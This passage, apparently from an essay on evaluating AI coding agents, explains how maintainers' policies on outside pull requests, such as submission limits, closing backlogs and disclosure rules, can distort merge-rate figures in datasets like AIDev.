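| A limit makes people choose, and they send 40 good ones and 10 bad ones | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| The project closes all outside pull requests | 100 | 0 | 0% |

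In the second row, the rate falls by 20 points although no agent has written worse code. In the third, it recovers because people have learned the rule, but the project still loses 20 changes that it would have merged. In the fourth, the limit works as its designers hope and agents look much better, but the improvement comes from people's choices about what to submit.

Merge rate is commonly calculated as a share of either all pull requests opened or only those decided, and closing a backlog lowers only the second figure. Suppose a project has received 1,000 pull requests, merged 400, closed 100 and left 500 open. It has merged 40% of those opened and 80% of those decided. If the maintainers then close 300 of the open ones unread, the first figure stays at 40% and the second drops to 50%. A researcher who leaves out open pull requests could therefore mistake the effect of a policy like DataFusion's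 for a sharp drop in quality.

These effects can't explain much of the low merge rates in AIDev, because its data end in 2025, when such rules were rarer. They matter more for data from 2026, though probably not for Amplifying's totals, which include many developers who merge their own agents' work. They could be large in popular projects that receive many pull requests from strangers.

Researchers could separate rejections caused by rules from those caused by the code, but they would need to record when each project adopted a rule and which pull requests it closed under that rule without a review. Maintainers sometimes leave that evidence, as when they cite an AI policy in flagging slop. A rule can also change which pull requests count as an agent's. De Icaza's fix for Godot was recorded as a rejected AI-assisted contribution because he disclosed how he had made it. If he had not disclosed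 this and Godot had merged the fix, the same code would have raised the merge rate for humans.
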